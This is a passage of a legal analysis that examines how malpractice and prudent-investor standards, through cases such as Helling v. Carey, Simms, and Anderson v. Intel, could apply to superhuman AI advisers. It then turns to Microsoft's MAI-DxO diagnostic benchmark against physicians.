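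The state legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the earlier law. It requires a patient to prove that the doctor failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". But in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the Washington Supreme Court held that the rule in *Helling* had survived, because the legislators had changed "practiced" in the bill to "possessed", and doctors may possess skills that they do not use.

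Peizer had already suggested a narrower way to preserve the decision. American courts have long let jurors decide without expert evidence when the carelessness is obvious to anyone, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The ophthalmologists' reason for not testing younger patients was almost entirely statistical. Peizer argues that once a court has heard how rare the disease is, it doesn't need medical training to decide whether the disease is too rare to justify a simple test.

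This seems right to me, and it explains when a court can safely overrule a profession. The court still needs experts to say how common the disease is, how often the test misses it and what harm the test does. But the experts have no special authority on whether $125,000 is too much to spend on saving one person's sight. In *Helling* the judges were entitled to decide that, but they did so without enough evidence about the disease and the test.

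### The Restatement of 2024

American courts have since moved towards *Helling*, though they have rarely gone as far. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, counted twelve states that had expressly rejected custom as the test by 2000, and nine more where the test was what a reasonable doctor would have done. Other states still defer to custom. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court upheld a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

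Peters advised the drafters of the 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice, part of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Doctors with below-average skill can still be competent.

The drafters decided against calling this a "reasonable physician" standard, although UNLV's teaching materials use that name. Peters thinks they feared the wording would leave jurors free to invent medical standards. An early draft would have made custom "presumptively" decisive, but lawyers for patients objected. As a compromise, the drafters called prevailing practices "usually" competent and often a useful benchmark, but left the final decision to what doctors regard as competent care.

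The difference matters when doctors do not follow their own standards. Suppose most doctors on a ward skip a routine check, although nearly all of them would admit that a competent doctor makes it. A custom test would not require the check, but under section 5 an expert can testify that skipping it is incompetent, and the jury can agree. Peters argues that such gaps between practice and standards are common. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests.

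But section 5 would probably not have helped Barbara Helling, because it lets a court look beyond doctors' usual practice only to doctors' opinions. Ophthalmologists thought that testing patients under 40 was unnecessary, and one who shared that view would regard Carey's care as competent. Unless Helling could find an expert who disagreed with the profession, she would have lost.

For the same reason, doctors who innovate face less legal risk under section 5 than under a custom test. Peters reports that university physicians often told him it was legally safer to keep using discredited methods than to abandon them. Under section 5, the oncologist who prescribed an AI system's unfamiliar combination of cancer drugs could call as witnesses colleagues who had read the trial results and considered the prescription competent, even if they had never written one like it.

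Critics of the change worry that jurors cannot evaluate medical evidence. Peters answers with studies that compare verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. Patients win about half of the trials that the reviewers think they should win, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those that the reviewers consider weak. The reviewers disagree with each other in 25 to 30 per cent of cases. Peters concludes that jurors who cannot choose between two experts usually find for the doctor, since the patient has the burden of proof. This is reassuring for doctors, but it would also protect a company sued over the advice of a superhuman system. If no expert can explain what was wrong with the advice, a cautious jury will find for the company even when the advice was terrible.

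A Restatement does not bind any court until that court adopts it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expected states to adopt it at different times and warned doctors that many courts would keep relying on prevailing practice. No state court appears to have adopted or rejected section 5 yet. Hunter (2026), in *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*, noted that the United States Supreme Court cited the new volume in both the majority and the dissenting opinions in *Chiles v. Salazar*. According to the American Law Institute, Justice Jackson quoted the definition of reasonable care in her dissent. But the case concerned free speech and a Colorado law on therapy for minors, so it did not settle how juries should decide whether a doctor was careless.

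### An untested treatment for two dying patients

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of "mad cow disease", destroys the brain as abnormal proteins build up in it. At the end of 2002 there was no cure, no drug slowed the disease, and patients lived an average of 14 months after their first symptoms. Jonathan Simms, 18, had been ill for 15 months, and a girl of 16, whom the court called JA, had been ill for three years. Both lay helpless in bed and could no longer make decisions, but they recognised their families, and Jonathan still smiled at his favourite dance music.

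Their parents wanted them to have pentosan polysulphate, a drug that doctors in Germany and the United States used for other conditions. A neurosurgeon, whom the court called Mr T, proposed to pump it into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. The parents asked the court to declare in advance that this would be lawful. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss heard the case in the England and Wales High Court. It is generally known as *Simms v Simms*, but the judgment appears as *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002).

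The main evidence came from experiments on animals by a Japanese neuropathologist, Dr Doh-ura. He infected mice with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. Untreated mice died after about 52 days. Those given a high dose from day 10 took 142 days to reach the same stage, and those treated from day 35 took 100 days. A medium dose from day 42 still extended life by about 40 per cent, to around 72 days. When he tested the drug's safety in dogs, several had seizures at the higher doses and five of them died, three with large blood clots in the brain. Mr T therefore planned to start at about 3 per cent of the high dose. He put the risk of a haemorrhage at no more than 5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the operation without the drug.

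The most senior expert on the disease in the case, Professor Will, wrote before the hearing that he did not think the treatment was in the patients' best interests. He had read the unpublished paper and believed that the mice had been healthy when their treatment began. If so, the experiments showed nothing about patients who were already very ill. Doh-ura then testified from Tokyo that the mice had begun to move abnormally by about day 35, so those treated from day 42 already had symptoms. Butler-Sloss discounted Will's written opinion because he had formed it under a misunderstanding. Will had in any case softened it when he testified.

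### What replaced professional practice

Butler-Sloss had to decide whether the treatment met the Bolam test and whether it was in the patients' best interests. She said that the test "ought not to be allowed to inhibit medical progress", and that nobody would have tried penicillin or transplanted a heart if doctors had waited for the profession's full acceptance. She still held that the treatment passed the test, because a responsible body of opinion supported it.

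She reached that result by relying on doctors' opinions instead of their practice. The doctors in court had not given the treatment and could not describe what colleagues did. They could only read Doh-ura's results, question him and say whether trying the drug would be irresponsible. Mr T was willing to carry out the treatment. Dr Knight, a neurologist who had worked on the disease, saw a rational basis for it and would give it if the family understood how slight the chance of success was. Will was doubtful but could not rule out a benefit.

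The body of opinion supporting the treatment was small and hesitant, and its most enthusiastic member was the surgeon who had proposed it. In an ordinary negligence case, a doctor cannot be his own supporting expert. I think Butler-Sloss could accept such weak support because she did not rely on it alone. Nobody had been harmed, the surgeon had come to court before operating, and she would make the final decision herself.

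That decision depended on best interests, which in English law include a patient's emotional and general welfare as well as their health. When a family asks the court to decide for a patient who cannot, the judge makes the choice and the doctors only advise. Butler-Sloss weighed a haemorrhage risk of up to 5 per cent against a benefit she called "unquantifiable". The drug might do nothing, or it might slow the disease for weeks, months or years. Hand's formula would have been useless because she had no figure for the benefit.

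The choice was easier because there was no alternative. Without treatment both patients would certainly die, so they had "very little to lose". She also gave considerable weight to the views of the parents, who understood the risks and thought even a slightly longer life was worth having. She concluded that both patients should receive the drug.

Her approval made the treatment lawful, but it did not oblige any hospital to provide it. On the day she gave judgment, a committee at Mr T's own hospital refused to allow the operation there. She also learned that two expert committees advising the government did not recommend the drug for patients with established disease, though they were due to reconsider in light of the latest information. A court's approval can protect a surgeon from the charge of acting unlawfully, but it only partly replaces professional acceptance, because the surgeon still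 needs an operating theatre and colleagues who are willing to help.

Jonathan Simms eventually received the drug. According to The Independent's *Father's legal fight wins son time, but raises ethical issues*, published about eight months after the ruling, his condition appeared stable and he had suffered none of the brain bleeding that experts feared. He remained bedridden and lived until 2011. His outcome is encouraging but proves little about the drug, because survival varied widely even among untreated patients, as Will had warned, and JA had already lived for three years without it. When another family applied for the same treatment in *EP v Trusts A, B & C* (2004), in the Medical Law Reports, only one patient had received it, so the first approval had added very little to the evidence available to the next judge.

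### Applying the two approaches to a superhuman adviser

A judge who decides a case as the Washington court did needs to know the risk. A superhuman adviser might estimate it much better than any doctor, and for each patient separately. If a system had estimated Barbara Helling's risk of glaucoma at 1 in 200, a $5 test would have cost $1,000 per case found, and not testing her would have been hard to defend. At an estimated risk of 1 in a million, the same test would have cost $5 million per case found.

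But the estimate will often come from the company being sued, so the court must be able to check it. A statistician could take all the patients to whom the system assigned roughly the same risk and count how many became ill. This is feasible for a risk of 1 in 200, but checking the risk of a rare harm requires a very large number of patients. Even if 75,000 patients went untested and none developed glaucoma, the statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was no higher than about 1 in 25,000. Researchers would also have to follow those patients for years, because the disease can remain hidden for a decade.

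Hand's formula may be more useful for the precautions around the advice than for the advice itself. Suppose that after each software update a company could rerun 1,000 old cases with known answers, at a cost of $2,000. If an update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that would cause $10 million of harm, and the rerun would catch it, the rerun prevents an expected loss of $100,000. A company that skipped it could not defend itself by showing that no other developer did it either. The court would need evidence about how often updates go wrong, but not anyone who could judge the system's medical advice.

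A court can apply the approach in *Simms* without a reliable figure for the benefit, provided that experts can assess the evidence for trying a new treatment, even one they could not have thought of themselves. A superhuman adviser that recommended an untried drug could point to experiments, or propose new ones, and human scientists could examine the results. If the adviser offered only its own confidence, they would have nothing to assess. The evidence needed also depends on the patient's alternatives. Jonathan Simms gave up almost nothing by trying the drug, but a cancer patient whose usual treatment works 60 per cent of the time would give up a good chance of survival, and so needs much stronger evidence that the new treatment is better.

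Judges could not approve advice in this way often. The hearing lasted two days and required four medical witnesses for two patients, while an AI system might advise thousands of people in an afternoon. For a few grave and irreversible decisions, though, approval in advance has an advantage over a negligence trial, because hindsight cannot distort a judgment made before anyone knows how the treatment will turn out.

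Such a hearing would still depend on experts who can tell when they have misunderstood the evidence. In Simms, Will misread the mouse experiments, and the mistake was discovered only because the court could question Doh-ura, who had done them. Butler-Sloss had good reason to accept Doh-ura's correction because the figures in his paper supported it. An AI system could also answer questions about its recommendation, but the experts would need similar data to check whether its answers were true.

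## The prudent investor rule and Anderson v. Intel: prudence without a close comparison

Trustees invest money for other people, and the results come late and depend heavily on luck, so American law judges trustees mainly by how they reach their decisions. It also lets a trustee who knows little about finance delegate the investing to someone far more skilled. Courts have already had to decide what such a trustee must do, and a client who relies on a superhuman adviser is in much the same position.

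### From safe investments to whole portfolios

The American rule began with *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830). Two trustees had invested a fund of about $50,000 largely in shares of manufacturing and insurance companies, and the shares fell. Harvard, which was to receive half of the fund, wanted the trustees to make up the loss, but the Massachusetts court refused to order this. It held that a trustee must observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term. English law, by contrast, allowed trustees to buy only securities backed by the Crown, as *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (Begleiter, 1999) explains.

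The court compared the trustees with sensible people looking after their own savings, not with other trustees. A judge can apply that standard without testimony from professionals, as long as sensible people understand the investment.

Later courts made the rule rigid. In *King v. Talbot* (1869), New York's highest court refused to let trustees buy ordinary shares, partly because it thought doing so handed the trust over to the company's directors. Judges treated a ruling on one investment as a precedent for all later ones, and many states published lists of permitted investments. A trustee could be liable for one bad investment even if the rest of the fund had prospered. Begleiter mentions studies from around 1940 in which trusts in states with the flexible rule earned almost twice as much as those in states with lists.

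Economists then gave lawyers a reason to stop judging investments one at a time. In 1952 Harry Markowitz set out a theory in which an investor considers the risk and return of the whole portfolio. Suppose two investments each have an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points. If their returns are unrelated, a trustee who puts half the money in each still expects 6 per cent, but the standard deviation falls to about 14 points. A court that examined each investment alone might forbid both as too risky.

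The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the American states, adopted this approach in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994. The Act bans no type of investment outright, but trustees must normally diversify, and courts judge each investment as part of the portfolio. By 2008, 44 states and the District of Columbia had enacted versions of it, according to a Supreme Court count cited in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* (Palkowski, 2026).

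Some trustees remained cautious. Iowa had passed a similar law before the Act, and Begleiter surveyed the state's trust departments seven years after that law took effect. The 61 that replied generally used modern financial theory, but a significant share still worried about liability for new kinds of investment.

Judging the whole portfolio protects an unconventional adviser from criticism of a single strange purchase, because an expert would first have to establish what the purchase contributes to the rest of the portfolio. But if a superhuman adviser chose 3,000 holdings for how they move together, human experts might be unable to say what any one of them contributed.

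### Hindsight, special skills and the pension standard

Under the Act, courts also judge compliance by the facts at the time of the trustee's decision "and not by hindsight", in the wording of the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003). A trustee who buys a sensible mix of shares a week before a crash has not breached the rule, while one who puts the whole fund into a single share has breached it even if the share doubles.

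A market loss therefore shows only what happened after the trustee invested, whereas a biopsy can show that the tumour was already there when the doctor read the scan.

Some trustees must meet a higher standard because of what they have claimed about themselves. Under the Utah Code's *Prudent investor rule* (2025), a trustee appointed on the strength of special skills has a duty to use them. This would help beneficiaries if a bank gained their confidence by advertising a superhuman system and a faulty update then made it no better than an ordinary fund manager. The bank could not defend itself by arguing that the system still matched ordinary fund managers. A court could compare the system with its earlier version, which is a more demanding comparison than any human. But the Utah rule is only a default that the trust document can weaken or remove, so a bank with good lawyers might never face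 the higher standard.

Congress wrote a related standard into the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). The act covers about 837,000 private-sector retirement plans with more than $12 trillion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). The people who manage a plan's investments are fiduciaries, meaning they must act for the members and not for themselves. They must show the care and skill of a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters" who runs a similar enterprise "with like aims".

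*Amory* required trustees only to be sensible with money, but ERISA requires fiduciaries to act as someone who knows about pension investing would. A fiduciary who invests badly out of honest ignorance is therefore in breach, so one who lacks that knowledge has good reason to hire somebody who has it.

### Delegating to a more skilled agent

For much of the twentieth century, trust law discouraged this. Under the *Restatement* of 1959, a trustee could take investment advice but had to choose the investments personally. *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (Langbein, 1994) describes how trustees avoided the rule by having advisers recommend investments and then approving them as a formality. In *Meek v. Behrens* (1927), a Washington court held that a trustee who delegated was liable for any loss to the trust, whether or not the delegation had caused it.

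Langbein, who led the drafting of the Uniform Act, thought the old rule made courts ask the wrong question. He considered managing a portfolio as specialised as stomach surgery, and thought nobody should expect a relative who serves as trustee to be able to do it. In his view, a court should ask whether the trustee took care over the agent, not whether she had formed her own opinion of each share. The *Restatement* of 1992 had already reversed the old rule, and under the *Restatement* a trustee can even be at fault for failing to delegate.

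Section 9 of the Act allows a trustee to delegate whatever "a prudent trustee of comparable skills" could properly delegate. She must take reasonable care in selecting the agent, set the scope and terms of its authority to suit the purposes of the trust, and periodically review its actions to check that it is performing well and keeping to those terms. If she does this, she is not liable for the agent's decisions.

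The comparison with trustees "of comparable skills" partly solves the problem of missing peers. If a retired schoolteacher looks after her nephew's trust and hires an agent, a court can compare her with other careful amateurs, however capable the agent is, because thousands of people are in her position and a judge can understand what they do.

But the nephew may then have nobody to sue. Langbein's draft requires the agent to take reasonable care "to comply with the terms of the delegation". If those terms require at least 30 holdings and no more than 5 per cent of the fund in any one company, an agent that picks 30 poor companies within that limit has complied. Other law, such as the regulation of investment advisers, may give the nephew a claim, but to succeed he would probably have to show that the choices were incompetent, which again requires somebody who can judge them.

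### Applying section 9 to AI

Palkowski argues that a trustee may delegate to an AI system under section 9. The Act does not define "agent", and he found no state or federal statute that excludes AI. Courts also focus on what the trustee did. He cites *O'Neill v. O'Neill*, in which an Ohio court examined how the trustee had selected, instructed and reviewed the agent.

Palkowski then applies the same duties to AI. Before choosing a system, the trustee should examine its past performance, data, methods, risk controls and conflicts of interest, and the competence of the company that sells it. He concedes that many systems are "black boxes", which may make it harder for a trustee to show that she chose prudently. The terms should specify which decisions the system may take, what it may buy, how much risk it may run and what benchmark it should meet. The trustee should keep control of material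 decisions, such as a change in the trust's objectives. She should monitor software updates and unusual results as well as returns, because the system may change while she is relying on it.

In *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, Tracz (2026) starts with the more familiar case of a human agent who uses AI. He argues that a trustee cannot exercise reasonable care without knowing about that use, and that she should then address it in the terms of the delegation and in her reviews. He also explains that investment is difficult for AI because markets change over time, financial data are limited, and random movements hide most of the useful information.

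Tracz's version fits the statute better. Section 9 imposes a legal duty on the agent, and Langbein's draft makes an agent who accepts a delegation answerable in the courts of the trust's state. Since software is not a legal person, the agent would have to be the company that runs the system. If the company licenses the software to the trustee but accepts no delegation, the trustee is only using a tool, and a court could treat every investment as her own decision. She would then lose the protection of section 9, and she probably wouldn't find out until she was sued.

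### What a trustee can check

Section 9 does not require a trustee to be able to do the agent's work, and much supervision takes no investment skill. A lay trustee can tell from a monthly statement whether the system has broken the 5 per cent limit. She can also compare fees, find out whether the system favours its owner's products, and ask the company what it tested before an update. She could set simple tests, such as telling the system that the trust must pay $100,000 in school fees next year and checking whether it keeps enough cash.

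Courts have dealt with monitoring failures that anyone could recognise and with others that take expertise to avoid. In *Stegemann v. Gannett* (2020), the fiduciaries had allegedly failed to monitor a fund for two years while auditors warned them about its risks. A person without financial training could see what is wrong with that. In *Appvion v. Buth* (2024), trustees of an employee share plan relied on an appraiser's valuation of the company, allegedly without scrutinising the appraiser's methods. To do better, a trustee would have had to understand valuation or pay another valuer to check the work.

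With a superhuman adviser, there may be no other valuer to pay. The trustee can still narrow the adviser's authority, for example by letting it choose only among ten large index funds. A human expert could then understand every portfolio it might produce, and the worst one would probably still be tolerable. But much of the adviser's advantage may lie in investments outside those ten funds. A trustee who insists on being able to follow the adviser's work gives up some of the benefit of hiring it.

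The standard could also fall too low. If no trustee can evaluate these systems, a prudent trustee of comparable skills can't either, and a court might accept whatever routine most trustees follow. To avoid this, the court could ask what independent testing was available and what it cost. If a trustee could have bought a $2,000 test report on a system that would manage $5 million, her inability to read the code would not excuse her for not buying it.

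### The Intel retirement funds

A long dispute over pension investments at the chipmaker Intel concerns a portfolio that few other managers would have chosen. Intel ran two types of fund for its employees. The target-date funds became more cautious as a member approached retirement, and the diversified funds kept a fixed mix of assets. After the 2008 crash, Intel's investment committee moved large sums from conventional shares and bonds into hedge funds, which trade many kinds of asset, and private equity funds, which buy companies to improve and resell them. It also put some of the money into commodities.

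According to the complaint, such assets made up about 6 per cent of the diversified fund at the end of 2008 and 37 per cent at the end of 2013. By September 2015 the share had reached 56 per cent in the version of the fund offered in Intel's main savings plan. The target-date funds held between 27 and 37 per cent in such assets at that time.

Share prices rose strongly over these years, and the Intel funds lagged. Winston Anderson, who worked at Intel from 2000 to 2015, sued in 2019 on behalf of the members. He claimed the committee had "drastically departed from prevailing standards of professional asset managers". According to October Three (2026), the members put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars.

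The trial court dismissed his complaint twice, and the second dismissal was final. At this stage an American court assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they make a breach of duty plausible. If they do, the claimant can demand the defendant's internal documents, a process called discovery. Anderson never reached discovery, so no court has examined how Intel's committee made its decisions. The trial judge held that Anderson had not identified a "meaningful benchmark", an investment similar enough to the Intel funds that a difference in results would suggest carelessness.

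The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Anderson v. Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee* in 2025. Judge Miller wrote that courts examine the methods a fiduciary used, given the information available at the time. A claimant can attack those methods directly, but Anderson knew nothing about them, so he asked the court to infer from the funds' returns and fees that the methods were poor. Miller held that anyone who argues this way must compare the fund with something "meaningfully similar", a requirement he based on ERISA's words "with like aims".

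Anderson had compared Intel's funds with the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies) and with categories of retail funds that held mostly shares. The retail funds aimed for growth, whereas Intel had told its members that its funds were meant to limit losses in falling markets and would lag slightly in rising ones. A chart in Anderson's complaint showed hedge funds in general doing worse than shares in good months and better in bad ones, as Intel had predicted.

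The disclosure is weaker support for Intel than it first appears. Both types of fund were default investments, which members received unless they chose something else. Until 2015, members under 50 in one of the two plans could not choose at all. Telling these members that their money would grow more slowly in good years gave them no way to avoid it. The disclosure does show what the committee was aiming for, which is the point the court relied on.

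Miller also noted that Intel had published its own benchmark, which combined market indices in the same proportions as the fund's assets. If the fund held 37 per cent in alternative assets, so did the benchmark. Comparing the fund with this benchmark would show whether Intel had picked good hedge funds, but not whether it should have held so much in alternative assets, which was Anderson's main complaint. A defendant who designs both the portfolio and the benchmark can leave its biggest decision, the mix of assets, out of the comparison.

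### Building a comparator

Anderson tried to allow for the difference in risk by alleging that the Intel funds took more risk for each unit of return than other target-date funds. Miller replied that a claimant "cannot make incomparable funds comparable simply by using a ratio", because Anderson had not identified any real fund with a similar level of risk and better returns.

A claimant can partly answer this problem by comparing the fund with a simple mixture of shares and cash. Suppose shares return 10 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 15 points, and cash returns a steady 2 per cent. A portfolio with two-thirds in shares and one-third in cash would return 7.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a complicated fund with the same standard deviation returned only 5 per cent, the mixture would have beaten it at the same measured risk. The claimant does not have to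 find another manager who sells the mixture, because the fiduciary could have bought both parts.

The answer is only partial because standard deviation counts unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses, while Intel wanted protection from large losses. If shares fell by half, the mixture would lose a third of its value, and a well-chosen hedge fund might lose much less. The period at issue in Anderson also included no crash in which that protection would have helped. Even so, the method could be useful for judging a superhuman adviser, since a court could build a comparator that matches the client's aims without finding another adviser who works similarly.

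### Judge Berzon and proof through process

Judge Berzon agreed with the whole decision but wrote separately to prevent other courts from reading too much into it. ERISA defines prudence by comparison with an imaginary prudent person, like the reasonable person in negligence law, so a claimant does not have to find a real one. Comparisons with real funds are only one kind of evidence that a fiduciary's methods were poor, and other evidence may be as good.

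Her simplest example is a manager who chooses shares by drawing bingo balls. A claimant who knew this could tell the court and would not need to mention the returns. In another example, a manager puts much of a pension fund into securities backed by lottery tickets. This investment is so plainly unsuitable that the claimant needs neither a comparator nor any knowledge of how the manager chose it. The manager would not be excused even if a ticket won.

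Berzon distinguishes two kinds of helpful comparison, one with a close alternative and one that shows unusual conduct. In *Braden v. Wal-Mart* (2009), a pension plan allegedly offered an expensive class of shares in mutual funds when a cheaper class of the same funds was available. Only the fee differed, so the plan's managers should have known in advance that members would do worse. In *California Ironworkers v. Loomis Sayles* (2001), a manager put nearly a third of a cautious plan's assets into one risky kind of mortgage security, but only 5 and 7 per cent of two other plans' assets. The difference alone did not prove carelessness, and the court also relied on the security's known risks and the plan's cautious guidelines.

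This is a better way to treat unusual advice than the Bolam test, under which a doctor who departs from every accepted practice loses the defence. Under Berzon's approach, a superhuman adviser's unusual portfolio would give the court a reason to look further, but the claimant would still have to explain why somebody should have known it was unwise.

Berzon's examples work because everyone understands bingo and lottery tickets. But if a system gave a pension fund a large holding in Norwegian salmon futures, a judge could not tell whether it had found a valuable hedge or made an absurd mistake. Berzon also writes that the law expects "only what is humanly attainable". That limit protects fiduciaries from impossible demands, but a company whose system normally does much better than humans could use it to excuse a serious lapse.

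### The objection from unusual conduct and the Supreme Court argument

Anderson argued in the appeals court that his case had no good comparator because Intel's approach "was unusual, if not unparalleled". Miller replied that Anderson was confusing Intel's aim with its methods. Many funds try to limit losses, even if few do it with so much private equity.

In the Supreme Court, Anderson's lawyers argued that a benchmark requirement leaves members without a remedy when conduct is "so beyond the pale that no close comparator even exists" (quoted by October Three). The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, argues in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that the requirement gives plan managers a safe harbour to gamble with workers' savings.

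The objection is too strong as a criticism of the Ninth Circuit, because both Miller and Berzon allowed claimants to attack an investment without using its returns. Nobody would need a benchmark to challenge the lottery tickets. But the objection is serious for investments that are unusual and hard to understand. Members who lack both a comparator and an expert cannot use returns, and they can say little about methods until they see the documents. The court would dismiss their claim before they could demand those documents.

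American appeals courts disagree about whether a claim needs a benchmark. In *Johnson v. Parker-Hannifin*, a Sixth Circuit panel held, two to one, that a benchmark may help a claim but is not essential. The National Law Review reports that every other appeals court to address the question imposes some version of the requirement.

The Supreme Court heard *Anderson* on 6 October 2026. Anderson's lawyer said the Ninth Circuit had in effect demanded a comparator almost identical to the Intel funds. Justice Kagan called this a "caricature" and said the Ninth Circuit had wanted apples compared with apples, but not with precisely the same apple. Justice Alito suggested that weak returns in one strong market did not show that reducing risk had been a bad choice. Anderson's lawyer conceded to Justice Gorsuch that allegations about performance are relevant only if there is some comparison.

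The federal government supported Intel but asked for a looser test than some courts apply. Its lawyer argued that a comparator should share the fund's goals but need not match its strategy or its balance of risk and reward. In *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*, Mejdrich (2026) thought the Court would probably rule for Intel. The Court does not appear to have decided yet, since Legal 500's *What The Intel 401(k) Lawsuit Means For Workers In Large Plans* (2026), dated 17 November, still treats the question as open.

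The government's test would suit a superhuman adviser much better than a rule that comparators must use similar methods. Perhaps nobody else invests as the adviser does, but its clients want ordinary things, such as an income from the age of 65 and no loss above 20 per cent in a year. Many human-run funds have the same goals. A claimant who could use those funds as comparators might at least reach discovery, though a difference in returns would still seldom prove much at trial.

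### Why returns alone rarely settle the matter

The main obstacle is luck. An adviser's excess return is her return minus the comparator's. Analysts often describe her results with the information ratio, which is her average yearly excess return divided by the standard deviation of her yearly excess returns. An adviser who beats the comparator by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. If her excess returns follow a bell curve, she will do worse than the comparator in about three years out of ten.

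After *n* years, the uncertainty in her average is 4/√n points, so the average is about 0.5 × √n times its uncertainty. By convention, statisticians call a result significant when this multiple reaches 1.96, because luck alone would produce a multiple at least that large, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time. The number of years needed is therefore about (1.96 / ratio)².

For a ratio of 0.5 this is about 15 years, and for a ratio of 0.2 about 96 years. Even then the test has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the adviser's skill. For an 80 per cent chance, the periods roughly double, to 31 and 196 years. The same figures apply to an adviser who is worse than the comparator by the same margin. Monthly returns do not help, because each month contains less information and more noise.

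The formula also shows why courts want close comparators. In *Braden* the two classes of shares rose and fell together, so the gap between them hardly varied and one year's fees were enough to reveal it. If a cautious fund averages 2 points a year less than a share index, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio is 0.2 and the court needs 100 years of results. Anderson's complaint covered about six years of heavy investment in alternative assets, from 2011 to early 2017. Over six years, a shortfall is significant only if the ratio is at least 0.8.

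Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, rather than 95 per cent confidence. This lower standard helps claimants less than it seems to, because a court applying it would have to know how common poor advisers are. Suppose an adviser has lagged its comparator by an average of 2 points a year over four years, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 4 points. That result is about 1.6 times as likely from a poor adviser, whose true average lag is 2 points a year, as from a sound one who matches the comparator over time. If half of all advisers are poor, the chance that this one is poor is 62 per cent, and the claimant should win. If only one adviser in ten is poor, the chance is 15 per cent. Nobody knows the proportion of poor advisers for a new type of AI system.

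AI makes it harder to judge an adviser by its returns. A company may update its system several times a year, so no version lasts long enough to build up a 15-year record. Developers can test systems on past prices instead, but if they test a thousand worthless ones, about 25 will still appear significantly better than the market by chance, and the company can advertise the best of them. Having many clients does not solve the problem either, because thousands of trusts that hold the same shares will rise and fall together. An injury rate among thousands of patients can be informative within months because patients fall ill largely independently of one another.

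Courts therefore tend to focus on how the fiduciary behaved. Goodwin's *ERISA Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in *Johnson v. Quest Diagnostics* the Third Circuit ruled for the fiduciaries despite evidence of poor returns, because they had monitored the plan's investments properly. For an AI adviser, useful evidence would include a release without the usual tests, an ignored warning or a hidden preference for the company's own funds. A court could recognise any of these without understanding why the system bought what it did. But a trustee could hold careful quarterly reviews, keep full minutes and replace nothing for ten years while the system invested badly, because nobody at the meetings could tell whether poor returns came from bad advice or bad luck.

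## Medical AI graded against physicians: the Microsoft and Utah cases

Medical advice is often easier to grade than investment advice, because a laboratory can sometimes confirm a diagnosis within days, while an investment adviser may need decades of results to show that she is skilled and not just lucky. Yet developers and regulators commonly grade a medical AI system by how often physicians agree with it. In 2025, Microsoft instead graded a diagnostic system against confirmed diagnoses in 304 difficult cases. Utah has relied mainly on physicians' agreement in a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

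### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases from hospital conferences, with the final diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI turned 304 of these cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into a test for doctors and AI systems.

Earlier tests usually presented the whole case at once. In this one, the doctor or system began with two or three sentences about the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answered, disclosing a finding only if the question or test would have revealed it. When someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the model made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis.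 Physicians who checked 508 of the model's replies had doubts about eight, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

Each round of questions cost $300, as a visit to a doctor might, and tests cost what a large American health system charged in 2023. These charges penalised anyone who ordered every test.

A second language model graded the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, using a guide that physicians had written. A score of four or more counted as correct and meant roughly that the patient's treatment would have been the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model on five, mostly because the model had graded too strictly.

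Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading theory. A fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795.

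Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

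The best physician scored 41 per cent. The AI systems were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on 56 of them. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap in scores.

### How far the results show superiority

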